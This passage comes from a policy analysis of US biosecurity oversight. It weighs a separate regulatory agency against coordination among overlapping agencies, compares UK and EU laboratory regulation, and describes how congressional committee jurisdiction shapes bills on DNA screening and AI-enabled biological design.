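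The best argument for a separate agency is that it would be independent, which matters even if it closes no gaps in regulation. NIH both promotes research and restricts it, and better coordination with other departments would not remove that conflict. Congress could reduce the conflict by creating a permanent review body outside the funding agencies, a much smaller change than merging a dozen programs.

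### Is overlap a fault?

Legal scholars who have studied shared authority in many fields are less hostile to it than biosecurity reformers are. Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) treats dividing authority as a choice Congress can make for good reasons. If two agencies share a field, each has some incentive to develop expertise and follow Congress's wishes, because the other might otherwise take the lead. The drawbacks include duplicated work and conflict between the agencies. Gersen also describes underlap, where a statute leaves part of a field to no agency, which corresponds roughly to a gap in biosecurity law.

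Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) acknowledges that shared authority can cause inconsistency and waste and let agencies avoid responsibility. But it argues that merging agencies is often impractical and may only move their disputes inside a larger organization. It instead recommends coordination tools such as duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and direction from the White House.

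HHS and USDA already run the Select Agent Program much as Freeman and Rossi recommend. The program is the best evidence in biosecurity that two departments can share authority without making a laboratory do everything twice, although departments with less similar jobs would find it harder to write an agreement to do so.

Overlap can also catch mistakes. Suppose a DNA screener and a review board each miss one dangerous project in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous project in a hundred will get past both. But if both rely on the same list of sequences, both will miss a new toxin that isn't on it.

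For AI designs, a second agency is therefore most valuable if it checks something the first does not. A screener examines the sequence, a supplier examines the customer, and a funding agency knows the purpose of the experiment. A merged agency could keep all three checks, but its managers would be under pressure to remove any that looked redundant.

Reformers can answer that much of the current overlap has no such value. The repeated laboratory inspections that the commission criticized take up staff time, and a shared inspection report would probably satisfy most offices. Gillum and colleagues also complain that agencies sometimes change their rules without consulting other affected agencies. Freeman and Rossi's tools address both complaints if someone makes the agencies use them.

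The two legal articles undermine the assumption that shared authority is a defect in itself, but neither is about biosecurity or gives a way to measure whether overlap in a particular field does more good than harm. They also give no reason to worry less about underlap, which is the larger problem for privately funded AI design.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The United Kingdom has gone further towards a single laboratory regulator. Its Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces rules on contained work with genetically modified organisms and dangerous pathogens, including in private laboratories. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in southern England. At the time, the agriculture department inspected laboratories for animal pathogens but was also a major customer of one on that site. The government then moved those inspections to HSE,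 a change that supports the reformers' argument about independence.

Other British responsibilities remain divided. The Home Office handles the security of listed pathogens, the Cabinet Office coordinates the national biological security strategy, and the science department wrote the guidance on screening DNA orders. The department released that voluntary guidance in October 2024, 14 years after HHS first published voluntary guidance in the United States.

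The European Union divides responsibility even more widely, since each member state chooses its own national authority. EU law requires laboratories to notify that authority before they start contained work with genetically modified microorganisms, whoever funds it. In December 2025, a month before senators introduced S. 3741, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening of DNA orders compulsory. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

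Hopkins treats the British and European measures as parallel to the American ones, and neither Britain nor the EU is clearly moving faster than the United States on DNA screening. Both cover private laboratories better than the United States does because their laws apply to the work itself instead of its funding. Britain has a largely centralized inspector, while the EU relies on 27 national systems.

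### How Congress divides the subject

Congress would have to pass any law that moves or creates these powers, and its committees are divided much as the agencies are. In the Senate, the health committee oversees HHS, the agriculture committee USDA, and the commerce committee NIST. The banking committee handles export controls, and the armed services committee oversees DoD. The House is divided similarly. Its Energy and Commerce Committee covers public health, and its Science Committee covers NIST.

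A bill that gives power to one department can often stay within one committee in each chamber. S. 3741, which would make the Commerce Department the regulator, went to the Senate commerce committee, and H.R. 10197 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The narrower H.R. 3029, which has passed the House, went through the House Science Committee.

A bill to create a biosecurity agency would take programs from departments that several congressional committees oversee. Each committee's chair could ask to review the bill, and could lose oversight of a program if it passed. This may explain why section 6 of S. 3741 calls for an OSTP study instead of transferring any programs. Hopkins lists jurisdictional limits and congressional gridlock among the obstacles to screening policy, which is much simpler than creating an agency.

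Merging agencies does not merge the congressional committees that oversee them either. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission complained that leaders of the newly created DHS had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. A biosecurity agency would be far smaller, but it might still answer to the health, agriculture, commerce and homeland security committees, each with its own priorities.

Congress can get around some of this through the defence bill, which it passes every year and whose core provisions the armed services committees control. Congress has used it to pass many of the recent provisions on biotechnology and AI, which helps explain why those provisions so often apply only to DoD. Members can add civilian measures, but they usually need the agreement of the committees responsible for them.

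Gillum and colleagues expect strong political resistance to any new agency, particularly from groups that prefer to stay unregulated. They also warn that a serious biological accident could suddenly reverse that resistance, and that Congress might then create powers much less carefully.
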